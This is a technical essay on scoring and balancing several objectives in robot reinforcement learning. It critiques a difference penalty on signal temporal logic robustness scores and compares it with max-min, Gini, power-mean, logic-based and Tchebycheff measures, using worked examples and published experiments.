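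Subtracting a measure of inequality from a measure of overall performance is common well beyond robotics. *Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) gives the general form, where a constant γ sets the trade-off between efficiency and fairness, and notes that a designer can instead cap inequality. According to *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation*, combining the mean with a typical measure of inequality can lead to inferior outcomes, although some measures avoid this when combined with the mean in the right way. Pairwise differences avoid it when λ is below 1/(n − 1).

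### The connection with the Gini index

The difference penalty is closely related to the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls it by far the most popular measure of its kind. The index is half the average absolute difference between two incomes, divided by the mean income. In terms of scores, this works out as

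Gini index = difference penalty / (n × total robustness).

The run [3, 0, 1] has an index of 6/(3 × 4) = 0.5, and [2, 1, 1] has an index of 2/(3 × 4), or about 0.17.

Dividing by the total makes sense for incomes, because doubling everyone's income then leaves the index unchanged. It works badly for robustness scores, which can be negative. The run [−1, 2, −1] totals zero, so it has no Gini index, and [−1, 1, −1] would have a negative one. Even when all the values are positive, minimising the index does not in general give Pareto-optimal results, because it is normalised by the total, as Do and Usunier (2022) point out in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*. They use the index to even out how much exposure a recommender system gives to different items, where the total is fixed and the division therefore makes no difference. The penalised total leaves out the division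 and can handle scores of either sign.

For every λ above 0 and below 1/(n − 1), the penalised total divided by n is a *generalised Gini welfare function*, a weighted sum of sorted scores in which worse scores get larger weights. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) train agents to maximise such functions, and require the weights to be positive, to decrease strictly from the worst score to the best, and to add up to 1. The weights in the penalised total fall by 2λ at each step from the worst score to the best and add up to n, so dividing them by n makes them add up to 1. With three specifications and λ = 0.1, the weights after division are 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27.

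Three properties follow, which Siddique and colleagues use to define a fair solution. Efficiency means that the best achievable outcome is Pareto-optimal, and it is the only one of the three that is lost when λ is above the limit. Equity, or the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that moving part of the gap from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement. Such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged and shrinks the penalty, so the penalised total has this property for any positive λ. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter which objective has which score. The penalised total is the same for [3, −2, 3] and [−2, 3, 3], so missing the goal counts exactly as much as driving into the hazard.

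### Whether equal scores are equally good

Siddique and colleagues assume that all the objectives are equal, without arguing for impartiality in general. The assumption is reasonable when each objective is the benefit to a different user. It is also reasonable for incomes, which are in the same currency and buy the same things when they are equal. It is much less clear why half a metre of clearance should count the same as arriving four seconds early, or why a robot should try to equalise the two. Puranic and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that specifications can differ in importance, and that a hard safety constraint matters more than a performance objective.

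Adding up scores and penalising their differences both require a judgement about how many seconds are worth a metre. The difference penalty also requires a judgement about where each scale has its zero. The zero doesn't affect how sums rank runs, because that ranking depends only on how much each score changes from one run to another.

Suppose we add 2 to every hazard score without changing either path. The shortcut becomes [3, 0, 3] and the detour [1, 3, 1]. Their totals rise to 6 and 5, so the shortcut still leads by 1. But the difference penalty falls from 10 to 6 for the shortcut and rises from 0 to 4 for the detour. The penalised totals are now 6 − 6λ and 5 − 4λ, so the detour wins only when λ is above 0.5, instead of 0.1. With three specifications, 0.5 is also the limit on λ, so no value below the limit makes the robot take the detour.

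In the preprint version of the proposal, Puranic and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling the reward as a whole by a constant does not change the best policy. Adding the same number to all three scores would be harmless, because the gaps between them stay the same. The proof does not cover a shift in only one specification's score.

The natural reply is that the hazard scores can't be freely shifted by 2. Zero separates satisfaction from violation, so the shift changes the specification to one that lets the robot go half a metre into the hazard. The shortcut doesn't violate that specification, so it is less surprising that the robot takes it. If the designer also agrees in advance on a common scale, as Puranic and colleagues assume, equal scores do have a shared meaning, because each is the same fraction of the best margin that the designer cares about.

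I think this reply only partly answers the objection, and we can use the robot to check how much it answers. A designer could reasonably replace "stay more than 0.5 m from the hazard" with "stay out of the hazard". This adds 1 to both hazard scores, so the shortcut scores [3, −1, 3] and the detour scores [1, 2, 1].

The penalised totals are now 5 − 8λ for the shortcut and 4 − 2λ for the detour, so the detour scores higher only when λ is above about 0.17. At λ = 0.15, rewording the rule makes the robot take the shortcut through the hazard, even though this violates both versions of the rule.

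Scaling can also move the zero by accident. In the earlier car example, the score for "speed below 50" ranges from −70 to 50. Converting that range to the interval from −3 to 3 with a single linear function maps −10 to zero, so a car that exceeds the limit by 10 gets the same score as one that only just satisfies some other specification. Puranic and colleagues suggest piecewise-linear functions, which can avoid this problem if they keep zero fixed and scale the positive and negative sides separately. However, one point below zero then represents a different change in speed from one point above it.

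A common scale also does not settle which specification matters more, and scaling up one specification's scores to give it more weight can make it count for less. Suppose a designer doubles all the hazard scores to make safety count for more. In a run scored [2, 1.5, 2], the hazard score was the lowest of the three, and at λ = 0.4 each extra point on it was worth 1.8. After doubling, the run is [2, 3, 2] and the hazard score is the highest. An extra point on the original scale now adds two points at a weight of 0.2, so it is worth only 0.4. For the shortcut, where the hazard score is negative, doubling works as intended and raises the value of a point from 1.8 to 3.6.

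## Training with the difference penalty and what the experiments show

Besides ranking existing runs, the penalised total can be used to train robots. Puranic and colleagues do this with AL-STL, an algorithm that combines STL with apprenticeship learning, which learns both a reward function and a policy from demonstrations. They released a preprint in November 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. Puranic's May 2024 dissertation brings the experiments together.

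### From five demonstrations to a policy

AL-STL needs a list of specifications and a few demonstrations, at least one of which must satisfy every specification. Each experiment used five. The algorithm stores them in a buffer of the best runs so far and then repeats five steps:

1. Work out a weight for each specification from the runs in the buffer.
2. Use those weights to infer a reward function.
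3. Train a policy on that reward together with the penalised total.
4. Collect new runs from the trained policy.
5. Update the buffer if the new runs have higher penalised totals.

The weights come from PeGLearn (performance-graph learning), the 2022 method that introduced the graphs of scores and gaps. It averages the edges over all the runs in the buffer. If two specifications then have edges in both directions between them, it subtracts the smaller from the larger. The remaining edges set the weights as they do for a single run, so lower-scoring specifications get less weight.

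Suppose the buffer holds two runs, the shortcut, [3, −2, 3], and the wide berth, [−0.2, 3, −0.2]. The shortcut's graph has edges of weight 5 from goal and time to hazard, and the wide berth's graph has edges of weight 3.2 in the opposite direction. Averaging over the two runs reduces these to 2.5 and 1.6, and subtracting one from the other leaves edges of weight 0.9 from goal and time to hazard. The hazard specification then gets about 6% of the specification weight, the same as from the shortcut alone, because the specification weights depend on which edges remain and not on their size.

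Puranic and colleagues justify giving the most weight to the specifications with the best scores by assuming that demonstrations accurately reflect what the demonstrators intended, so a high score is a sign of priority. To test whether people order specifications the same way, they had 146 participants watch videos of simulated driving, rate the driver on three specifications and rank the specifications. On a scale where 0 means identical orderings and 1 means that every position differs, PeGLearn's orderings were on average 0.475 away from the participants', compared with 0.66 for random orderings. This is some evidence that the graphs describe driving as people see it, but not that a robot should make its scores equal.

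The assumption about intentions also becomes harder to defend after AL-STL's first update, because the buffer can then contain the robot's own runs. A high score in those runs may only mean that a specification was easy to satisfy.

To infer a reward, the algorithm ranks the runs by the weighted sum of their scores. It gives the states in a run rewards that rise along the run if the run satisfies a specification, and negative rewards if the run violates one. A neural network or another regression model then predicts rewards for states that no run has visited.

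Training either adds the penalised total to a run's return as a bonus or includes it as a term in the loss, the quantity being minimised. The learner therefore optimises a mixture of the inferred reward and the penalised total. Even when λ is large enough to give the detour a higher penalised total than the shortcut, the robot may take the shortcut if the inferred reward favours it strongly enough.

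### What the improvement proof establishes

Puranic and colleagues recommend updating the buffer with a "strategic merge". In the version they analyse in most detail, the algorithm compares the new runs' mean penalised total with the buffer's. If the new mean is higher, it pools the two sets and keeps only the runs that score above the buffer's old mean.

Let the old mean be f and the mean of the new runs f + k, with k above zero. If the buffer had m runs, there are c new ones and the merge discards d runs from the pool, the buffer's new mean is at least

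f + ck / (m + c − d).

The improvement is also clear without the algebra, since every run that stays in the buffer scores more than f. Replacing the whole buffer with the new runs also gives an improvement, as long as their mean is higher than that of the old runs.

From this they conclude that the algorithm improves the policy and the reward in each cycle, under an assumption about exploration. The derivation shows only that the buffer's mean rises whenever the new runs have a higher mean. To claim that training will produce such runs, they rely on the agent continuing to explore, in theory for an unlimited time.

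The new runs are also only a sample of the policy's behavior. A policy that crosses a hazard in a quarter of its runs will produce five runs in a row without crossing it about 24% of the time, so a buffer of five runs can improve by luck.

A higher mean also does not imply that the runs are safer or better balanced. For example, with λ = 0.3, which is below the limit for three specifications, a buffer containing the detour (penalised total 3.00) and the shortcut (1.00) has a mean of 2.00. The robot then produces the wide berth (0.68) and the line that clips the edge of the hazard (3.88), with a mean of 2.28. The merge keeps the detour and the line that clips the hazard, and the buffer's mean rises to 3.44.

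If the next two runs both clip the edge, their mean is 3.88. The merge then discards the detour, because 3.00 is below 3.44. The mean has risen twice, as proved, but every run left in the buffer violates the hazard specification.

The proof doesn't establish Pareto optimality either. When λ is below its limit, the run with the highest achievable penalised total is Pareto-optimal, but a mean can keep rising without reaching that total. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting specifications, among other things, may keep the buffer from reaching the theoretical maximum.

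### Tasks with little conflict

All the experiments took place in simulation. For the robot tasks, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on an expert-written reward, and Puranic and colleagues tested the final policy in 100 runs with randomised targets. Puranic reports the following settings and results.

| Task | Specifications | λ | Limit on λ | Test success | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
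| Grid worlds | 3 | – | 0.5 | 100% | – |
| Reaching a target (two robots) | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 100% | – |
| Placing a cube | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 96% | – |
| Opening a door | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | – |
| Safe navigation | 3 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 28% |
| Closing a cabinet | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 19% |

In the grid worlds, an agent had to cross a small board to a goal, avoid unsafe squares and take as few steps as possible. The demonstrations were uneven, so the three specifications began with different weights. By the end of training, all three weights were one third and the penalised totals were at their maximum, which is the clearest sign of balance in any of the experiments.

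It also shows that the specifications did not conflict, since one run could get the best score on all of them. Such a run also has the highest total without the penalty, so the penalty does not change which policy is best, though it might change how quickly training finds that policy.

The results were much the same in the reaching tasks, in which a robot arm had to bring its tip to a target and a surgical robot had to reach a needle, both as quickly as possible. Speed and precision barely competed, since Puranic and colleagues report penalised totals of about 2, the most that two specifications with a top score of 1 can give. With λ = 0.9, the worse score has a weight of 1.9 and the better one 0.1, so even a penalised total of 1.9 would require the worse score to be about 0.95 or higher.

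For cube placing, where each score could reach 3, the penalised total reached about 6 out of 6. The robot learned to pick the cube up when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find behaviour not shown in any demonstration. They may be right, but ordinary exploration could also explain the behaviour.

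Opening the door was harder. Only three of the five demonstrations succeeded, and this was the only task to use the strategic merge, with a buffer of 20 runs. The other tasks replaced the whole buffer at each update. The final policy opened the door in all 100 tests. The dissertation lists three specifications for this task: get within 2 cm of the handle, turn the hinge past 0.3 radians, and finish within 500 steps. The first two support each other, because reaching the handle is a step towards opening the door. The time limit was also the length of an episode, so a run's time margin could fall to zero but never below it.

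### Tasks with hazards

The navigation task is closest to the running example. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal on a map with eight hazards, and the positions of the robot, goal and hazards changed in every episode. In the cabinet task, a robot arm on a mobile base had to close a drawer while staying out of a risk zone as much as possible.

Crossing a hazard in the navigation task incurs a cost of 1, but neither the published paper nor the dissertation defines "mean cost" or explains why it is a percentage. It could be the share of test runs in which the robot crossed a hazard, the share of time the robot spent in hazards, or the average number of crossings per run. Under any of these readings, some runs violated the hazard specification, which requires the cost to stay below 1 throughout.

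If the figure is a share of runs, the results look a lot like the shortcut. Every run in the cabinet task closed the drawer, so 19 of the 100 runs closed it and also entered the risk zone. In the navigation task, at least 26 of the 100 runs reached the goal but crossed a hazard on the way.

It is unclear how much of this cost was avoidable. Puranic notes that when hazards are placed randomly, even the best policy may be unable to avoid them all. Policies trained on expert-written rewards had similar costs in both tasks, as did a recent imitation-learning method in the navigation task. AL-STL reached similar costs with a fifth of the demonstrations and half the training steps, but Puranic and colleagues do not report that it was safer.

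The way the hazard specification is written may also matter. If the cost can only be 0 or 1, the margin is 1 for a clean run and 0 for a run that crosses a hazard. Suppose that positive margins on every specification range from 0 to 1. Crossing a hazard then loses a full point and gains at most one point on time, because no run can exceed the time limit. Even without a penalty, the plain total would rank a clean run at least as high as a crossing run that got equally close to the goal. The remaining cost would then have to come from the inferred reward, imperfect learning or unavoidable hazards. However, Puranic also relates the cost to distance readings, so the scores used in training may have been finer than 0 or 1.

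In the cabinet task, λ was set to its limit, so the penalised total also did not depend on the best score. The same may be true of the navigation task, but the dissertation's table of settings has merged columns, and λ for that task could be read as either 0.3 or 0.5.

### The missing comparison

Most comparisons with other methods concern the number of demonstrations. In the preprint, Puranic and colleagues compare their five demonstrations with other methods' 50 for the reaching arm and 100 for the surgical robot. For the larger grid world, a standard method for inferring rewards needed 300.

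The advantage is less clear for the cube and the door. The preprint's summary table lists 16 demonstrations on both tasks for OPIRL, the best competing method that infers a reward, but according to the text OPIRL used between 4 and 16. On the door task it succeeded with 4, although training was less stable than with 16.

AL-STL also receives a precise, human-written definition of success, which the imitation methods lack. Puranic cites this extra information to explain why the dissertation's wider framework outperforms earlier methods. For the grid worlds, the explanation is the choice of reward-inference algorithm. Both explanations seem plausible, and neither involves the penalty.

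Measuring the penalty's effect would require the same training with λ = 0, which neither version of the paper reports. The nearest substitute is the earlier work on PeGLearn, which inferred a reward once from demonstrations and used no penalty. Puranic and colleagues trained a simulated industrial robot to reach a goal among three obstacles, using 30 demonstrations, half of them failed. With one learning algorithm, the robot succeeded in 79% of tests, compared with 81% for an expert-written reward. With another, it succeeded in 90%, compared with 93%. So inferred rewards could come close to expert ones without the penalty. But the task, the robot and the number of demonstrations all differ from the later experiments, and AL-STL added repeated reward inference at the same time as the penalty.

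No later study appears to test the penalty separately. Newer work takes other approaches. *TGPO* (2025) breaks an STL formula into subgoals and constraints that must hold throughout, and rewards progress stage by stage. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Puranic, Schirmer, Baras and Belta that repairs imperfect demonstrations.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to design. It needs a task with a real conflict, such as a hazard on the direct route to the goal, and a clear way round so that every crossing is avoidable. The demonstrations, training time and rule for updating the buffer should stay the same while λ varies, for example from 0 to 0.4 with three specifications. Setting λ to 0 still leaves total robustness in the bonus, so adding a version with no bonus would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra information. The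 experiment should also include a plain weighted sum, with its hazard weight tuned as carefully as λ.

The results should include each run's full score vector, since violations can go unnoticed in a success rate. If the penalty works as intended, a larger λ should reduce hazard violations but somewhat increase the time taken. The effect should mostly disappear in tasks like reaching, where the specifications barely conflict.

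Such a test would also need many more runs. If 28% is the share of navigation runs that crossed a hazard, 100 test runs give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 23% would take roughly 1,200 test runs for each value of λ. Those runs would need to be spread over several separately trained policies, because two training runs with the same λ can turn out differently.

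## Other measures of balance, from the worst score to power means

The difference penalty is one way to reward balance. Many alternatives come from welfare economics, where the scores are people's incomes or benefits and the aim is to find the best distribution. Each measure turns a score vector into a single number.

### Three tests for a measure of balance

Siddique and colleagues define a fair solution by three properties, which can serve as tests for any measure of balance. A measure passes the dominance test (efficiency) if a run that dominates another always gets the higher value. It passes the order test (impartiality) if swapping scores between objectives leaves the value unchanged, and the transfer test (equity) if moving part of the gap between two scores from the higher to the lower raises the value.

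Total robustness passes the dominance and order tests but fails the transfer test. Moving a point from the shortcut's goal score to its hazard score gives [2, −1, 3] but leaves the total at 4.

The dominance and transfer tests are enough to decide some comparisons. If we spread the wide berth's surplus clearance evenly over its three scores, [−0.2, 3, −0.2] becomes about [0.87, 0.87, 0.87], which the detour dominates. Any measure that passes both tests therefore ranks the detour above the wide berth.

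The three tests don't determine whether the shortcut or the detour is better. The penalised total passes all three at λ = 0.05 and at λ = 0.2, but it ranks the shortcut higher at 0.05 and the detour higher at 0.2. The tests also don't treat zero as a special value, so a measure can pass all of them and still rank a path across the edge of the hazard highest.

The order test is unsuitable when some objectives matter more than others. Siddique and colleagues (2026) cite methods that favour some users and treat the others equally. These methods require knowing in advance whom to favour and by how much. A robot's designer might similarly treat the goal and time objectives equally but give the hazard objective priority. The transfer test is then doubtful too, because it assumes that the lower of two scores is always more urgent.

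### The worst score and its smooth version

The simplest measure of balance is the worst score, which signal temporal logic uses for "and". The *max-min* criterion selects the policy with the highest worst score. This is the detour (1), rather than the shortcut (−2) or the line that clips the edge of the hazard (−0.2). A run that satisfies every specification with some margin beats a run that violates one, whatever the other scores are.

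The drawback of max-min is that it ignores every score except the lowest. A run scored [0.9, 3, 3] loses to the detour, although it scores only 0.1 lower on one objective and 2 higher on each of the others. Max-min can also rank a dominated run equal to the run that dominates it, so it passes the dominance test only in a weak sense. It also passes the transfer test only in a weak sense.

The worst score is also awkward to train on, because the learner's target changes abruptly whenever a different objective becomes the lowest-scoring one. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with a standard method that keeps oscillating around the best compromise. The paper's proposed remedy is to find the Pareto front first and then search along it.

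A *soft minimum* smooths out the jumps and takes some account of every score. One common version is

−τ ln[(e^(−ρ₁/τ) + … + e^(−ρₙ/τ)) / n],

where the designer chooses τ above zero. Low scores dominate the sum because e^(−ρ/τ) grows quickly as ρ falls. When τ is close to 0, the result is close to the worst score, and when τ is very large, it is close to the average. At τ = 1, the shortcut gets −0.91 and the detour gets 1.

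The soft minimum passes all three tests and works with negative scores. Adding the same number to every score raises the result by that number, so the ranking doesn't change. However, the protection against violations depends on τ. The clipped edge beats the detour once τ is above about 1.3, and the shortcut beats it once τ is above about 8.8.

### Max-min reinforcement learning since 2024

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train on the worst score by learning a set of weights. The method takes the minimum of a policy's average returns rather than the minimum within each run.

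If the weights add up to 1, a policy's weighted average return is at least as high as its worst return. The highest weighted average that any policy can reach is therefore an upper bound on every policy's worst return. Park and colleagues show that with the right weights, the best achievable worst return equals this bound. Their algorithm alternates between training a policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the bound, which tends to shift weight towards objectives with low returns.

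Even the right weights can leave ties. In Roijers and colleagues' task with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the right weights are equal, so the first two actions tie. Always choosing the same one of them gives a return of 0 on one objective, whereas choosing between them by a fair coin flip averages 1.5 per step on both. The algorithm therefore adds a small reward for randomness, which breaks the tie in favour of a nearly even mixture.

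One test was a maze with one item of one type and three of another. The new method collected 0.96 and 2.88 items on average, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for training on the average reward. An older max-min method collected only 0.64 and 0.60. It took the minimum inside each learning update, so at first it learned only on the rare occasions when the agent collected both types. An agent can collect everything in this maze, so the objectives don't really conflict, and the result mainly reflects how well each method learns.

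Traffic lights are a better test, because a green light for one road means a red light for another. Each road's return is its negative waiting time at the junction. The worst road's return was −1,455 with the new method, −1,837 with the older max-min method and −2,397 with the average reward.

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, treat the problem as a game in which a learner chooses the policy and an adversary chooses the weights to minimise the learner's weighted return. Their algorithm, ERAM, rewards the adversary for spreading the weight across objectives. Without this reward, the adversary would put all the weight on the worst objective, so adding it amounts to replacing the worst return with a soft minimum. With the shortcut's scores as returns and τ = 1, the adversary would put about 98.7% of the weight on the hazard.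 A variant, ARAM, draws the weights towards objectives whose rewards tend to move with those of the worst one.

The table gives the worst return in three versions of the traffic task, averaged over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Method | Four roads | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |
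| Older max-min method (DQN) | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| 2024 method | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |

Despite its earlier advantage, the 2024 method did worse than the older one in both tasks with uneven traffic. Its score for four roads differs from the −1,455 in its own paper. Park and colleagues had averaged the returns of five trained policies before finding the worst road, while Byeon and colleagues found each policy's worst road first. ERAM also trained faster, taking 111 minutes for four roads instead of 346.

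Byeon and colleagues caution that max-min works best when the objectives have the same units. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) accordingly applies max-min only to objectives of the same kind, such as comfort on different floors of a building, and puts a limit on anything else, such as power use.

| Task | Limit on cost | ARAM: cost, worst return | Average reward with limit: cost, worst return | Max-min with limit: cost, worst return |
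|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling a building | 180 | 276.9, 664.3 | 171.4, 620.9 | 178.7, 639.8 |
| Walking robot | 50 | 620.7, 101.3 | 47.8, 83.0 | 28.3, 92.2 |
| Traffic lights, CO₂ emissions | 70,000 | 88,748, −19,700 | 67,887, −27,830 | 69,147, −25,229 |

ARAM broke the limit in every task, which is unsurprising because it had no information about the limit. Of the two methods that stayed within it, max-min had the higher worst return in all three tasks.

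### Generalised Gini weights

A generalised Gini welfare function is a weighted sum of scores sorted from worst to best. It ranges from max-min, when all the weight is on the worst score, to the plain average, when the weights are equal. If each weight is much larger than the next, it becomes the *leximin* rule, which compares the worst scores first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. With positive, strictly decreasing weights, it passes all three tests.

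The penalised total is the special case in which the weights fall in equal steps. With three specifications and λ below its limit of 0.5, it gives the worst score less than two thirds of the total weight, which is too little to rank a detour scored [0.8, 0.8, 0.8] above the clipped edge. Freely chosen weights can give the worst score more. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the clipped edge gets 0.76 and this detour gets 0.8, and the robot still gains by improving its best score.

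The drawback is that the designer has to choose a list of weights, and a natural-looking list may give the worst score too little weight. In their 2020 experiments, Siddique and colleagues made each weight half the previous one, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for three objectives. With these weights, the shortcut scores 0.14, the detour 1 and the clipped edge 1.17. The original detour beats the clipped edge only if the worst score gets more than 62.5% of the weight.

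Those experiments adapted three standard learning algorithms to maximise a generalised Gini function and compared them with the originals, which maximised the average. The tasks were:

- managing the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat
- controlling the traffic lights at a junction of four roads
- sharing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre

The adapted algorithms got higher Gini scores in all three tasks, as expected, since they were trained for them. They also had a lower coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across objectives divided by the mean. In the conservation task, they raised the density of the scarcer species but reduced the combined density of the two somewhat. Average waiting times at the junction also rose somewhat, though Siddique and colleagues describe the loss as limited.

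These results are good evidence that the average can neglect some users, but they are less informative about the choice of Gini weights. With 16 computers and weights that halve at each rank, the four worst-served computers get about 94% of the weight and the best-served one gets about 0.0015%, so the measure was close to a smoothed max-min. The objectives in each task also had the same units, unlike the robot's goal, hazard and time.

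The newer paper by Siddique and colleagues shows why low inequality alone is a poor sign of success. In a task of gathering gold, gems and stones, two rival methods had a low coefficient of variation but collected little. One of the new methods had the highest Gini score, even though its coefficient of variation was higher because it collected more of its most plentiful resource.

### Power means and the Nash product

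A *power mean* raises each score to a power p, averages the results and then undoes the power:

[(ρ₁ᵖ + … + ρₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The power mean is the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the scores, as p approaches 0, and the worst score as p falls towards minus infinity. Kim, Moondra and colleagues, in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, describe power means as a widely used family of welfare functions.

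If all scores are positive, power means with p below 1 pass all three tests. Power means with p above 1 fail the transfer test because they give higher values to uneven scores.

The geometric mean ranks runs the same way as the *Nash product*, which multiplies the scores. For positive scores, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising one score from 1 to 2 makes up for another falling from 4 to 2.

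Multiplying scores can rank runs wrongly when some scores are negative. The product ranks the detour, at 1, above the shortcut, at 3 × (−2) × 3 = −18, which seems right. But it ranks a run scored [−2, −2, 3] above both, at 12, because the two negative signs cancel.

The obvious repair is to add a constant to every score first, but the choice of constant can decide the answer.

| Added to every score | Shortcut | Detour |
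|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 1 × 6 = 36 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| 10 | 13 × 8 × 13 = 1352 | 11 × 11 × 11 = 1331 |

The shortcut ranks first whenever the constant is above about 8.3. With a large constant, a one-point change is a small percentage of any score, high or low, so the product ranks runs in almost the same order as the plain sum.

A constant of 3 seems natural for the robot because its scale starts at −3. With that constant, the clipped edge has a product of 6 × 2.8 × 6 = 100.8, which beats the detour's 64. A smaller constant doesn't solve the problem, because the constant has to be above 2 to make the shortcut's scores positive, and the clipped edge wins for any constant above about 0.5.

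Lowering p gives the worst score more protection. With 3 added to every score, the power means are as follows.

| p | Shortcut | Clipped edge | Wide berth | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 4.33 | 4.93 | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 3.30 | 4.65 | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.25 | 4.34 | 3.41 | 4.00 |
| −3 | 1.44 | 3.80 | 3.15 | 4.00 |
| Minus infinity (worst score) | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 4.00 |

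The detour beats the clipped edge only when p is below about −2.2.

Power means are easier to justify when the scores are naturally positive. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a closely related weighted formula to combine several rewards when training language models on human feedback. It assumes that every reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum. Such a formula fails the order test when its weights are unequal, which is intentional.

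### Power means inside logical formulas

El Mabsout and colleagues use power means as the basis of a small language, Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL). The designer first expresses each objective as a *fulfilment* between 0, complete failure, and 1, complete success. Formulas then combine the fulfilments:

- "x and y" is a power mean with p at or below 0, so the less fulfilled objective counts for more.
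- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y" is "not (not x and not y)", which favours the objective that is already doing better.
- A priority offset δ between 0 and 1 replaces x with (x + δ)/(1 + δ). This makes x look more fulfilled than it is, so the learner attends to the other objectives first.

Offsets let a designer abandon the order test in a controlled way. Suppose we convert the robot's scores to fulfilments by adding 3 and dividing by 6, then combine them with the harmonic mean. The clipped edge gets 0.72 and the detour 0.67. If we give goal and time an offset of 0.5 and the hazard none, the clipped edge still gets 0.72 but the detour gets 0.74. The detour now ranks higher because the offset reduces the clipped edge's advantage on goal and time.

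The conversion to fulfilments matters as much as the formula. If a designer gave every violation a fulfilment of 0, any "and" that included a violation would also be 0. The shortcut and the clipped edge would then both score 0, but the learner would get no partial credit for near misses.

FPL also scores each objective by a discounted average of its fulfilment over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step inside the hazard lowers the average by at most 0.01. A rule such as "always stay clear of the hazard" would therefore need a different kind of score.

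El Mabsout and colleagues tested FPL with their own learning algorithm on four standard simulated control tasks. They counted how many steps each algorithm needed to reach a set level of the task's original reward. Their headline gain of "up to 500%" in sample efficiency is relative to Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm from 2018. They give Soft Actor-Critic's step counts only in a chart, but the text gives figures for CrossQ, which they treat as the state of the art, and DDPG, on which they based their own algorithm.

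| Task | FPL | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopping on one leg | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

FPL was about six times as fast as DDPG but only about twice as fast as CrossQ. The result is more impressive because the FPL agents trained on redesigned objectives but were still judged on the original reward. However, their algorithm also included a new correction for overestimated values, so the speed-up may not be due to the power means alone.

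A further experiment on the hopping task compared the same algorithm with and without FPL. After 48,000 steps, its average reward was 2,289 with FPL and 750 without it. Without FPL, agents often earned about 1,000 by standing still, because the original reward is a sum of separate terms, including one for staying upright. The FPL formula gave standing still a fulfilment of 0.000038, since it required every part of the leg to move forward. This is good evidence that, at least in this task, "and" can prevent agents from neglecting some objectives as they can under a sum. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm performs worse than its rivals after long training. None of the four tasks involved a hazard to avoid.

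### Distance from the best value

The *Tchebycheff* measure looks at how far each score falls short of the best achievable score on that objective. If zᵢ is the best score on objective i and wᵢ is its weight, the measure is the largest of the weighted shortfalls,

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − ρᵢ),

and the best run is the one with the lowest value. Suppose the shortcut and the detour are the only options and the weights are equal. The best scores are then [3, 1, 3]. The shortcut falls short by 3 on the hazard, and the detour falls short by 2 on goal and time, so the detour wins.

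Unlike a weighted sum, this measure can select any Pareto-optimal run, even where the front bends inwards. It selects a given run when each zᵢ is slightly above the best achievable score on that objective and each weight is 1 divided by the run's shortfall there. The run's weighted shortfalls then all equal 1, so another run could get a lower value only by having a smaller shortfall on every objective, which would mean that it dominates the chosen run. Park and colleagues similarly note that weighted max-min can reach different parts of the front as the weights change.

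The main weakness is that the answer depends on the best values, which can change when an irrelevant option appears. If the robot can only clip the edge or take the detour, the best scores are again [3, 1, 3]. The clipped edge's largest shortfall is 1.2 and the detour's is 2, so the robot clips the edge. Adding the wide berth, which the robot doesn't end up taking, raises the best hazard score to 3. The clipped edge's largest shortfall becomes 3.2 and the detour's stays at 2, so the robot now takes the detour.

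If the best scores are all equal and the weights are all equal, the Tchebycheff measure ranks runs exactly as max-min does. Otherwise it fails the order test, and it can fail the transfer test because the lower of two scores may be closer to its best value.

The table compares the measures on the three tests and on three runs. The soft minimum uses τ = 1, and the Gini weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The Nash product and harmonic mean are computed after adding 3 to each score. FPL uses the harmonic mean and the offsets described above, and the Tchebycheff measure uses equal weights and a best score of 3 on every objective.

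| Measure | Dominance | Order | Transfer | Shortcut | Clipped edge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total robustness | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Worst score | Ties possible | Yes | Ties possible | −2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Soft minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | −0.91 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.14 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Nash product | Yes, if scores are positive | Yes | Yes, if scores are positive | 36 | 100.8 | 64 |
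| Harmonic mean | Yes, if scores are positive | Yes | Yes, if scores are positive | 2.25 | 4.34 | 4 |
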